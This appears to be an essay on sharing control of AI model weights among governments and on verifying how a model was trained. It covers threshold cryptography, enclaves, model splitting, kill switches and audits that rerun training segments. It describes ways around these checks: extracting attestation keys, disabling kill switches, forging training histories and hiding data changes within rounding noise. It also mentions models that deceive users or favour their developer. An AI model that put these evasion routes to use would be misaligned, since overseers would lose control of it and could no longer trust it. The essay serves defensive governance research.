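In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme, which splits a secret among *n* parties so that any *t* of them can recover it and fewer learn nothing. This is better than cutting the key's digits into three pieces, because each custodian would then know a third of the key, and if one of them lost its piece, nobody could open the file again.

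Suppose three custodians want any two of them to be able to recover the number 5. They can use the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. It works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The custodians each receive one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 (the remainder of 11) and 3 (the remainder of 14).

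The secret is the value of the line at zero. If the first two custodians meet, they see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step. That change of −8 equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The last two see a change from 0 to 3, which also gives a slope of 3. Going back two steps from 0 gives −6, which equals 5 modulo 11. The first and third custodians get the same answer.

A custodian who has only the 8 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8; if it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on through all eleven possible secrets. The computer was equally likely to choose any slope, so the 8 is no evidence for one secret over another, and more computing power would not help the custodian.

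Larger groups use curves instead of lines. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree *t*, and any *t* + 1 shares recover it. If nine countries want any six of them to be able to open a file, they need a polynomial of degree five and a prime number much larger than 11.

The custodians also have to make sure that nobody knows the whole key at the start. They can do this by generating it jointly, with each contributing some of the randomness. But no threshold scheme can show that an engineer didn't copy the weights before anyone encrypted them.

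### Why a running model is harder to protect

When enough custodians combine their shares, a computer rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights. Ordinary AI chips work on unencrypted numbers, so the weights stay unencrypted in the machines' memory for as long as the model runs. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Whoever controls the building where the machines are kept could copy the weights and would no longer need the custodians.

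Training has the same problem in a worse form. The new weights come into existence unencrypted, in the data centre that trains them.

A more demanding goal is for several parties to train a model together so that each must consent to every pass through it, both in training and in use. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, examined whether this was possible. There are four main ways to attempt it, and they differ greatly in speed and in whom the custodians have to trust.

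### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets the custodians run a model without ever putting its weights together. Each custodian holds a random-looking share of every number and calculates with its own shares, and they combine their results to reconstruct only the final answer.

Suppose one weight is 5, and two custodians hold it as 9 and 7, which add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. They can multiply it by an input of 4 without either of them seeing the weight. One calculates 4 × 9 = 36, which is 3 modulo 11, and the other calculates 4 × 7 = 28, which is 6. Their results add up to 9, the right answer, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is also 9 modulo 11.

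This was easy because both knew the input. After the first few steps, the numbers inside the model depend on the secret weights, so the custodians have to keep those numbers in shares too. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, describe the usual way to multiply two shared numbers, *x* and *y*. The custodians prepare random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c* in advance, all in shares. They then reveal *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, which disclose nothing about *x* and *y* because *a* and *b* are random. Each can now calculate its share of the product from the identity

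*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

The custodians must exchange messages for every round of such multiplications, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for each word. Steps other than simple sums and products, such as turning scores into probabilities, are slower still. Zhang and colleagues report that these steps take up more than 77% of the time. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, normally runs in under a second but can take more than 60 seconds when run this way.

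The speed has improved. In *CRYPTGPU*, Tan, Knott and colleagues (2021) moved all the calculations onto graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. They split both the data and the model among three servers, any two of which could together recover them. They estimated that their system could train AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on a modest set of pictures in just over a week, compared with more than a year for the previous best system.

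Modern language models are far larger than AlexNet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of the security of AI services, cites a system called PUMA that takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion weights. The messages between the parties cause only some of the delay. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of 50 to 200 times on small models even when a single laptop was the only party and exchanged no messages.

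Much of the recent progress also doesn't address the custodians' need to keep the weights hidden. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made one of the fastest two-server systems 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, but it normally treats the weights as public and hides only what the user typed.

Most of these systems also assume that the servers follow the instructions and don't share what they see with one another. This may be reasonable for two competing cloud companies with a contract, but governments set up joint custody because they think one of their partners might cheat.

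### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version disguises each number as a power of two, so 3 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 16. Someone who multiplies 8 by 16 gets 128, which is 2 to the power of 7, and so has added 3 and 4 without seeing either number. Unlike this toy version, which is trivial to break and can only add, real schemes are secure and can also multiply. However, each operation uses up some of an encrypted number's accuracy, so the computer must regularly perform a computationally intensive refresh called a bootstrap.

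For joint custody, the developer could encrypt the weights with a key split among the custodians. The host would run the model without being able to read the weights or the answers, and several custodians would have to help decrypt each answer. This comes closest to requiring consent for every use, but it is the slowest method.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an encrypted input of 128 tokens through a model with 8 billion weights. This took 366 seconds on one H100, an advanced Nvidia chip that does the same work on unencrypted data in a small fraction of a second. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same chip. But only the user's input was secret, and the server held the weights unencrypted. Encrypting the weights as well would probably slow the calculation further, since multiplying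 two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

Writing an answer takes longer than reading a prompt, because the model has to run again for every token. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran the smallest version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 model with the whole process encrypted. On one H100, reading the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each new token took another 544 seconds. At that rate, an answer of 100 tokens would take more than 16 hours. *TurboFHE* (2026) presents a way to spread such work automatically over several chips, which shortens the wait but still requires a great deal of computing and memory.

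### Protected chip enclaves

An enclave is a protected part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted and is designed to stop even the machine's owner from looking inside. The weights are unencrypted only within the enclave, so the chip can calculate with them there at nearly full speed.

The custodians would first agree on a program, for instance one that answers questions but can't retrain the model or export its weights. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. Each custodian checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its share of the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read. Once enough shares have arrived, the chip rebuilds the decryption key internally and decrypts the weights. If the host changes the program, the fingerprint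 changes, and the custodians can refuse to send their shares.

Outsiders could also benefit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which auditors examine a model inside enclaves and store a certificate of it in a public registry. A user could then request a matching certificate with every answer to confirm that it came from the audited model. However, developers may update their models more often than auditors can examine them.

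Enclaves can run with little loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that they reduced the output of H100 chips by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with carefully configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of technology, but their lower figure is not far from the one Chrapek and Copik obtained at a university.

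The security of enclaves is less certain. Reuel and colleagues point out that researchers have found many weaknesses in the enclaves of ordinary processors and that AI chips have had little independent testing. Physical attacks are a particular concern because a host state can take its machines apart. In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted the keys that sign attestations by placing a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. A host with such a key could convince the custodians that they were sending their shares to a genuine enclave when they were not.

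Manufacturers could seal the hardware in a case that erases its secrets when someone opens it. Reuel and colleagues note that AI chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections to one another, both of which have to pass through the case. They also note that there is little evidence of how well such cases work in practice, and they describe using enclaves to share control of a model as still hypothetical.

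An enclave also requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, whose signature is the custodians' only proof that the chip is genuine. Nvidia and Intel, which made the chips in the B200 tests, are both American companies. If joint custody is meant to protect other countries against the United States, those countries would be relying on companies that an American government could pressure.

### Splitting the model itself

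Martic and colleagues considered multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption too slow for training large models. They cited an overhead on each multiplication of more than 24 times for multi-party computation and more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption. They instead proposed giving each party some of the model's layers, the successive steps of calculation that turn an input into an output.

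In a model split between two parties, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs an input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation and measures the error. He adjusts his layers and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust hers. Neither can use or train the model without the other, and it runs at close to normal speed.

The weakness is that Bob might be able to train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues therefore measured security as the share of the original training cost that he would need to do so:

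H(α) = min E[ *C′*(ℓ_α) / *C*(ℓ_α) ]

Here *C* is the number of training steps the original model took to first reach the error level ℓ_α, and *C′* is the number the attacker needs to reach the same level. E is the average over repeated attempts, and the minimum is over all retraining methods available to the attacker. The error level is ℓ_α = αℓ\* + (1 − α)L₀, where L₀ is the error of an untrained model and ℓ\* is the lowest error the original reached, so an α of 1 means recovering full performance.

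If the untrained model had an error of 10 and the best model had an error of 2, an α of 0.75 would set the target at 4. If the original training run reached 4 after 50,000 steps and the attacker got there in 10,000, the score would be 0.2. A score near 0 means that the missing part offers almost no protection, and a score of 1 means that the attacker does no better than by training from scratch.

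In each experiment, the researchers trained a model, reset one part of it to random values and retrained it. They assumed a strong attacker who had all the other weights and all the training data. They used two image classifiers and three programs that had learned to play video games, and tried up to four ways of retraining. Retraining the whole model, rather than just the missing part, usually worked best.

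Recovering the full performance of either image classifier took about 40% of the compute used in the original training. Recovering lower levels of performance often took much less. The game-playing programs were harder to rebuild, apparently because a damaged program plays badly and so produces little useful experience to learn from. Rebuilding them became much easier when the researchers gave the attacker recordings of the undamaged program's play. The number of weights in the missing part made surprisingly little difference.

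Martic and colleagues advise caution about the 40% figure, since an attacker might well find a faster method than the few they tried. Even if the figure held for a current model, it might not deter a government, because stealing the other layers would save $600 million on a training run that cost $1 billion.

In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights between a client's computer and outside servers connected over the internet. The model produced about 40 tokens a second on one machine, but only about one a second when its middle layers ran on two sets of servers. They argue that the weights stay safe as long as one server is honest. But the experiments by Martic and colleagues suggest that dishonest servers holding the rest of the model could retrain the missing layers.

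*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who collect a model's parts one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. Its method repeatedly scrambles the parts in ways that cancel out. Suppose one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. Doubling the first and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5, which still make 30. But an attacker who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it gets 15. For real models, the method uses large random matrices in place of the factor of 2.

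Long and colleagues found that scrambling the parts every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time, and that the attackers they tested needed at least 60% of the original training data to join mismatched parts. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) had set a higher standard for such models, under which no group should be able to extract one for less than it would cost to retrain it. Long and colleagues tested only models with about a billion weights or fewer. Scrambling also doesn't protect against custodians who pool all their parts at the same moment, which a group of governments could easily do.

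Splitting a model by layers poorly suits a rule such as six of nine. If each founder held different layers, all nine would have to take part. To let any six run the model, a project could cut it into 126 parts and give each part to a different group of four founders. Any six would then have every part, and any five would lack exactly one. But those five would have more than 99% of the model and could try to retrain the missing part. With Shamir's scheme, five holders learn nothing about the key from their shares.

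### What each method costs now

| Method | Reported speed or overhead | Main weakness for joint custody |
|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | About five minutes per token with 7 billion weights (cited by Zhou and colleagues) | Most systems assume that custodians follow the rules and don't collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | 366 seconds to read 128 tokens with 8 billion weights (Fan and colleagues) | Too slow, and this test left the weights unencrypted |
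| Enclaves | 1% to 8% less output when well configured (Asad and Grunseid; Chrapek and Copik) | Custodians must trust the chip maker, and the host can attack the hardware |
| Splitting by layers | From 40 tokens a second to about one (Shrestha and colleagues) | Holders of the other layers can retrain the missing ones |

These results come from different models and machines, so they give only a rough ranking. General estimates for the two cryptographic methods also vary. Reuel and colleagues write that even the best encrypted systems run about 100 times slower than normal. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates that homomorphic encryption makes full language models 10,000 to 100,000 times slower, apparently without measuring it. On either estimate, a project serving millions of people would have to use enclaves or layer splitting, or do without divided control while the model runs.

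The developer would also have to agree to joint custody. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that customers needed the provider's help to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. A sceptical outsider therefore has to persuade the company or its government to build in joint custody.

### Six of nine founding members

MacAskill's plan for an international project, published by Forethought, would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and distribute parts to each of the nine founding members. Decrypting them would need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI.

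Under the voting rules, no measure can pass if the United States opposes it, but the custody rule gives each founder equal weight. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Germany could decrypt the model without American agreement, as could 27 other groups of six. Doing so might break the treaty, but it would be technically possible.

The United States would probably notice this and object. The project could match control of the key more closely to the votes by splitting the key into two numbers that add up to it. The United States would hold one number, and the other eight founders would share the second through a five-of-eight threshold scheme, so decryption would require the United States and at least five partners. However, the United States could make the model permanently unusable by destroying its number.

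Six partners acting without the United States would still need computers. The plan puts half of the project's computing power in the United States and spreads the rest over other founding countries. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the partners could probably run it on their half. This may be an advantage, because the United States would gain less by seizing the machines on its territory if its partners could keep running the model on theirs.

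The American half is a greater danger to the custody rule. The project would presumably normally run its model in American data centres, with the consent of at least six founders. Without enclaves, the unencrypted weights would then be in buildings that the United States controls. The partners' shares would protect the stored file but not the copy in use.

The plan's second safeguard is a set of kill switches for the data centres, available to the leaders of all nine founders. They would let a partner respond if the United States took control, and would let the United States stop six partners who had decrypted the model without it.

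The plan doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone. If one could, the project would be exposed to mistakes and blackmail. If each of the nine independently had a 2% chance per year of using the switch without good reason, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 17%. Requiring two to act together would reduce that to about 1.3%. But a leader who discovered a real takeover would then need to convince another in time.

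A kill switch also has to work against the people who guard it. A government that planned to seize a data centre would start by disconnecting the switch. In a safer design, the chips would stop unless the custodians regularly renewed their permission, so cutting the connection would shut the model down. Reuel and colleagues list a related idea, chips that run a model only after checking a licence, among unsolved research problems.

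### How likely the custodians are to fail

A high threshold makes collusion harder but also makes it easier to lose access to the model. Suppose each of nine custodians has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and another independent 10% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because of a war, a technical failure or a political dispute.

| Shares needed, out of nine | Chance that corrupt custodians can unlock the model | Chance that too few custodians are available |
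|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

On these invented numbers, MacAskill's choice of six looks sensible, because collusion is very unlikely and the custodians can nearly always reach the model when they need to. If the American share were compulsory, as in the two-number scheme above, the chance of losing access would rise from 0.8% to about 10%, mostly because the United States alone could cause the loss.

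The calculation depends heavily on the custodians being independent. All nine might keep their shares in the same brand of security device or rely on the same maker's enclaves. If there is a 2% chance that a flaw in the shared product exposes every share, that is about 300 times the chance of six custodians being corrupt, and raising the threshold to nine would not reduce it. The custodians would gain more by using different equipment, software and suppliers, though if the weights have to run on Nvidia chips, they will still depend on one company for that step.

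Political pressure can also affect several custodians at once. An American government that wanted the model might not need to corrupt five of its allies separately if it could make the same threat to all of them.

Outsiders would also have to trust this group. China would hold no share under the plan, and unless the enclaves published their attestations, it would have no direct way of knowing when the founders had decrypted the weights. Even a founder might not know, because any six could combine their shares without asking the other three.

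### The dual-key missiles

Governments have shared physical control of a dangerous technology before. In 1958 Britain agreed to host 60 American Thor nuclear missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union. The Royal Air Force operated them from 1959 to 1963. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could carry out a nuclear strike with them by itself.

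The British government could therefore tell its public that the missiles would not be used without its consent, and the American government kept custody of the warheads, as its own law required. Each government also knew whom it was trusting. The British could have overpowered the few Americans present at the missile bases in Britain, but neither government thought this likely.

In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe where allied aircraft carried American nuclear bombs, and were uneasy to find that in some places a single American sentry stood between the bombs and the pilots. The United States then began fitting its weapons with coded locks so that a stolen bomb would not work. An enclave is an attempt to protect a model in the same way, by building the lock into the chip instead of relying on guards.

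Missiles are easier to control jointly than AI models, because nobody can copy a warhead in an hour. If the British had seized a Thor missile, the Americans would have known it was missing and could have counted the rest. But if a host copied a model's weights, the original would still be in place and its partners' keys would still appear to work.

### What consent to run a model covers

Custodians who unlock an AI model know much less about what it will do than the two officers with the Thor keys knew about their missile. The custodians can compare the file's fingerprint with the one they approved to confirm that it is the same model, but nine honest governments could still unlock a model that had learned to deceive its users or to favour the company that trained it.

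The custodians also can't approve each thing the model does, because a popular model answers millions of requests a day. They would instead approve a version of the model and a program to run it, and then leave it running. The program could enforce some limits, for example by keeping logs or refusing commands to retrain the model. Within those limits, the model's behaviour would depend on what it had learned in training.

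Developers update their models often, so the custodians might have to approve a new version every few weeks. A fingerprint can show that the file has changed, but not whether the change corrected a fault or taught the model to put one founder's interests first. To give informed consent, the custodians would need evidence about how the developer trained the new version and how it behaves.

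## Checking that training used the agreed target

Evidence about how a developer trained a model can help check the second claim in a pledge, that training used the agreed target, but outsiders mostly have to take this claim on trust. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their training data, but in practice tended to make general, unverifiable ones, especially about the later stages of training, when they teach a model how to behave.

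Researchers have proposed a method closer to a financial audit. The developer would keep a complete training record, and verifiers, who might be inspectors or the staff of partner governments, would check a random sample of it.

### Rerunning parts of the training

The parties first agree on the model specification, the data and the training code. The developer then publishes a cryptographic hash of each. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing one comma in the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same number. The developer can therefore commit to a dataset without showing it to anyone, and cannot later swap it for another without changing the hash.

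During training, the developer regularly saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, which divide the run into segments. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit* that each checkpoint must contain the model's weights, the running averages that guide their adjustment, the state of the random number generator and the program's place in the data. If a checkpoint contained only the weights, even an honest rerun from it could produce different weights.

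When training ends, the developer seals the record by publishing a hash that covers all of it. The verifiers choose segments only after that, using random numbers that nobody could have predicted, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could cheat in the other segments. For each chosen segment, the verifiers load the checkpoint at its start, run the agreed code on the agreed data, and compare the result with the checkpoint at its end. They also confirm that the last checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the model the custodians hold.

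*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out much of this design for governments that want to check one another's large training runs. It builds on an older technique for proving who owns a model. Checking governments is harder because a government hiding a forbidden run might spend more on faking a training history than honest training would cost, which a thief claiming a stolen model as his own would not do.

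Such a forger already has the weights and needs a plausible training history that ends with them. The crudest method is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point. A subtler one is to rearrange or invent training data that pushes the model towards those weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) block both methods in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* by calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data. If the forger changes a single item, the starting weights and the order both change, and the false history no longer produces the forger's weights.

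Choi and colleagues also define a standard for a sound method. It must accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false record that a forger could feasibly compute, where both δs are far below one half. They do not claim that their tests meet this standard, and describe them as an opening proposal.

One of those tests can be done without a rerun. A language model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this effect as the model's average error on unseen text minus its error on a given training item. If the errors are 3.0 and 2.8, the score is 0.2. The score normally peaks at the checkpoint right after the training segment containing the item, so a checkpoint that shows no trace of the segment just before it is probably fake. The researchers tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million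 weights and on other models with up to 1 billion. With 1% of the data, their new tests would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

The test exposed records that falsely presented two separate runs as one or listed data the developer hadn't used. But it can't find data the developer secretly added, because the verifiers don't know what to look for. When the researchers added extra text to one of the 18 segments in a GPT-2 run, the test showed nothing unusual. However, the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and rerunning it revealed the difference. A modest addition to a few segments would escape both checks.

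### Why honest reruns can differ

A developer can honestly repeat a training run on the same data and get different weights. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the second 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

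AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes such differences between generations of Nvidia chips, even in the basic instruction for multiplying matrices. These differences cause tiny discrepancies in the results, which grow over many steps.

One answer is to accept a close match. If *W*₀ is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, *W* the developer's checkpoint at the end and *Ŵ* the verifiers' result, Choi and colleagues measure the error as

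‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W* − *W*₀‖),

where the double bars stand for distance. If each run moved the weights by 50 units and they finished 1 unit apart, the error is 2%. The verifiers accept anything below an agreed limit. The trouble is that a dishonest developer can also use this margin, since any alteration smaller than the ordinary noise will pass.

Other researchers have tried to remove the noise. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer calculate with more digits than it needed, round the results, and share its rounding decisions with the verifier. They got exact matches across three types of Nvidia chip, on models with up to 117 million weights. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and reproduced their matrix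 multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. With this method, the developer can train at full speed and the verifier does not need the same chips.

The most complete demonstration so far comes from Gensyn, a company that trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone could check the training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine, from data-centre chips to Apple computers. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. It hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. At the speeds Gensyn reports, a single H100 chip would take roughly a day to rerun 100 steps.

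Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100s and cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimised software. Partly because of this cost, Gensyn trained its model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on standard tests. The software that makes the results match is proprietary, so the volunteers still depend partly on Gensyn.

### How many segments to check

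Rerunning all of the training would be the surest check, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited. If a developer altered a share *f* of the training segments and verifiers check *n* segments at random, the chance that they find at least one altered segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of segments are altered, the chance with 300 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If one segment in 10,000 is altered, it falls to 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%.

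The table applies this to a run of exactly 10,000 segments, in which verifiers never check the same one twice.

| Altered segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

If the original run cost $1 billion, 300 reruns would cost about $30 million and 9,500 would cost $950 million.

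Random checks will usually catch a developer who trained on a different dataset throughout. They will usually miss a targeted change in a single place, which matters because a small amount of training data can be enough to change how a model behaves. Checking later segments doesn't help because, as Xia and colleagues point out, every step after the change may be a correct calculation from weights that are already wrong.

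Verifiers could concentrate their checks on suspicious training steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how abruptly the reported error changed and how far the weights moved, then checked the highest-ranked steps more often. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps in which they had altered the size of the adjustments, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases and increased it by 38% in another. These comparisons slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers knew which steps they had altered when they set the number of checks.

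In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) sign a compact record of every update during training and replay a random 1% of the updates. They report near-certain detection of any amount of altered data large enough to matter. But their tests spread the alterations evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random checks to detect. A single false update would have only a 1% chance of being replayed.

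For a pledge to humanity, it may be better to check the most relevant part of training completely. Developers mainly use the model specification in the later stages. If those stages took up 500 of the 10,000 segments, verifiers could rerun all 500, plus a few hundred chosen at random from the rest, with less than a tenth of the compute used in the original run.

Current methods are also weakest in the later stages of training. These stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grading program scores them. The data does not exist until training is under way, so the developer can't publish its hash in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to this kind of training, and Shavit found no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it. Verifiers could rerun a segment from the logged answers and scores, but they would struggle to rule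 out that the developer had picked answers that pushed the model in a direction the developer wanted.

### Attestation and who must be trusted

Attestation might let verifiers check a training run without rerunning any of it. The training chips would sign a statement of which program they ran and on which data, much as an enclave attests to the program that runs a finished model.

Shavit proposes combining the two methods. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of them. In his example, this happens once every ten days on average. The developer would later have to produce a training record that accounts for each hash. The chips would run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the developer couldn't simply install a version that stored no hashes.

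As with enclaves, everyone has to trust the chip maker and whoever holds its signing keys. The chip maker could sign firmware that contains a hidden way to turn off the logging, and so could a thief or an intelligence agency with the key. Shavit acknowledges that a government might suspect the chip maker of working with the developer.

The owner of a chip can also tamper with it, but most physical attacks leave damage, so Shavit would have inspectors examine a random sample of chips. Manufacturers could publish the designs of their security components so that outsiders can look for hidden flaws, but somebody must then confirm that the factory built the published design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly by researchers at the American institute RAND, lists this check among the problems that still need research.

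Rival governments may find it easier to trust equipment outside the chips. They could jointly inspect a device that records the data passing between machines, then compare the recording with the declared training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be added to existing chips, but nobody has yet shown how to use the recorded traffic to confirm that a data centre ran only the declared job.

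Liu and Sharma's method needs no special hardware, but its practical version relies on a disguised checking program on the developer's own machines. They assume the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. Verifiers would have to trust the people who wrote it and trust that it can withstand attack, perhaps by a government.

An honest record of one run also doesn't rule out a second, secret run. Shavit estimated how many inspections it would take to catch a large undeclared run, using about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips in existence, a 90% chance of detection within 30 days would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector carried out 1,000 of these, the work would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But his system isn't designed to detect small runs, and a small run could be enough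 to retrain a finished model to favour its owner. The custodians would have to prevent that by controlling the weights.

### Scale and readiness

The methods have advanced quickly, but researchers have tested them on models much smaller than the leading ones.

| Work | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, before reruns | Misses small additions of data |
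| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Less time and storage than cryptographic proofs | Very small models |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times ordinary training | Too expensive for a project in a race |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Relies on a checking program that nobody can forge |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion | Depends on how many steps verifiers rerun | Covers only the fine-tuning of a small add-on to a finished model |

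Liu and Sharma consider their system ready for academic and openly released models, but a model with a trillion weights would be about 500 times the size of the largest one they trained. Assessments of what governments could use against a determined cheat are more cautious. Shavit called his framework a high-level design rather than a finished solution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates cryptographic proofs of training as needing research and development.

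Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The researchers expect that states could get around all three until research makes substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

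### What a co-owner could see

Outsiders see what a company chooses to disclose. Even METR's staff at Anthropic could not rerun a model's training, because they can't see its architecture. OpenAI's assessors see only what each assessment allows.

A co-owner can demand the full record as a condition of paying for the project. It can also insist on the procedure before training starts, since a developer can't later supply checkpoints and random seeds it didn't save. The custodians could then refuse to approve a new version until verifiers had rerun the training segments they chose.

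Co-owners can also place their own engineers inside the project. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for technical methods that don't work yet. With engineers from several countries on site, a manager who wanted to add a secret dataset would have to deceive or recruit many of them. This is probably the strongest practical argument for choosing joint ownership over inspecting a private company, at least while the technical methods are immature. Countries outside the project would get much less assurance from this arrangement.

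The drawback is that verifiers need access to what a project most wants to protect. They have to load the checkpoints, and the last checkpoint is the finished model. If each of nine founders appoints five people with full access, and each person has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 36%.

Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes, and later loads the matching data and checkpoints into the cluster. The verifiers' program reruns the chosen segments there, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. Verifiers would learn whether the record was genuine without being able to take a copy. The two sides would still have to agree on who supplies the chips and who guards the building.

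Cryptography could in principle make the building unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer could prove that it had trained correctly on data with a given hash. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the last. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a trillion-weight model would take about a day.

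Some newer proofs are faster because they prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that show only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation they require doesn't depend on the length of training. Such a proof may be useful to a customer, but it doesn't show which target the developer used in training.

In a joint project, the trusted cluster could rerun segments of training while a larger group from all member states reads the sample answers and grading instructions from the later stages. Those documents contain most of the evidence about whose interests the developer taught the model to serve, and leaking them would probably do less harm than leaking the weights.

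### What a correct record leaves open

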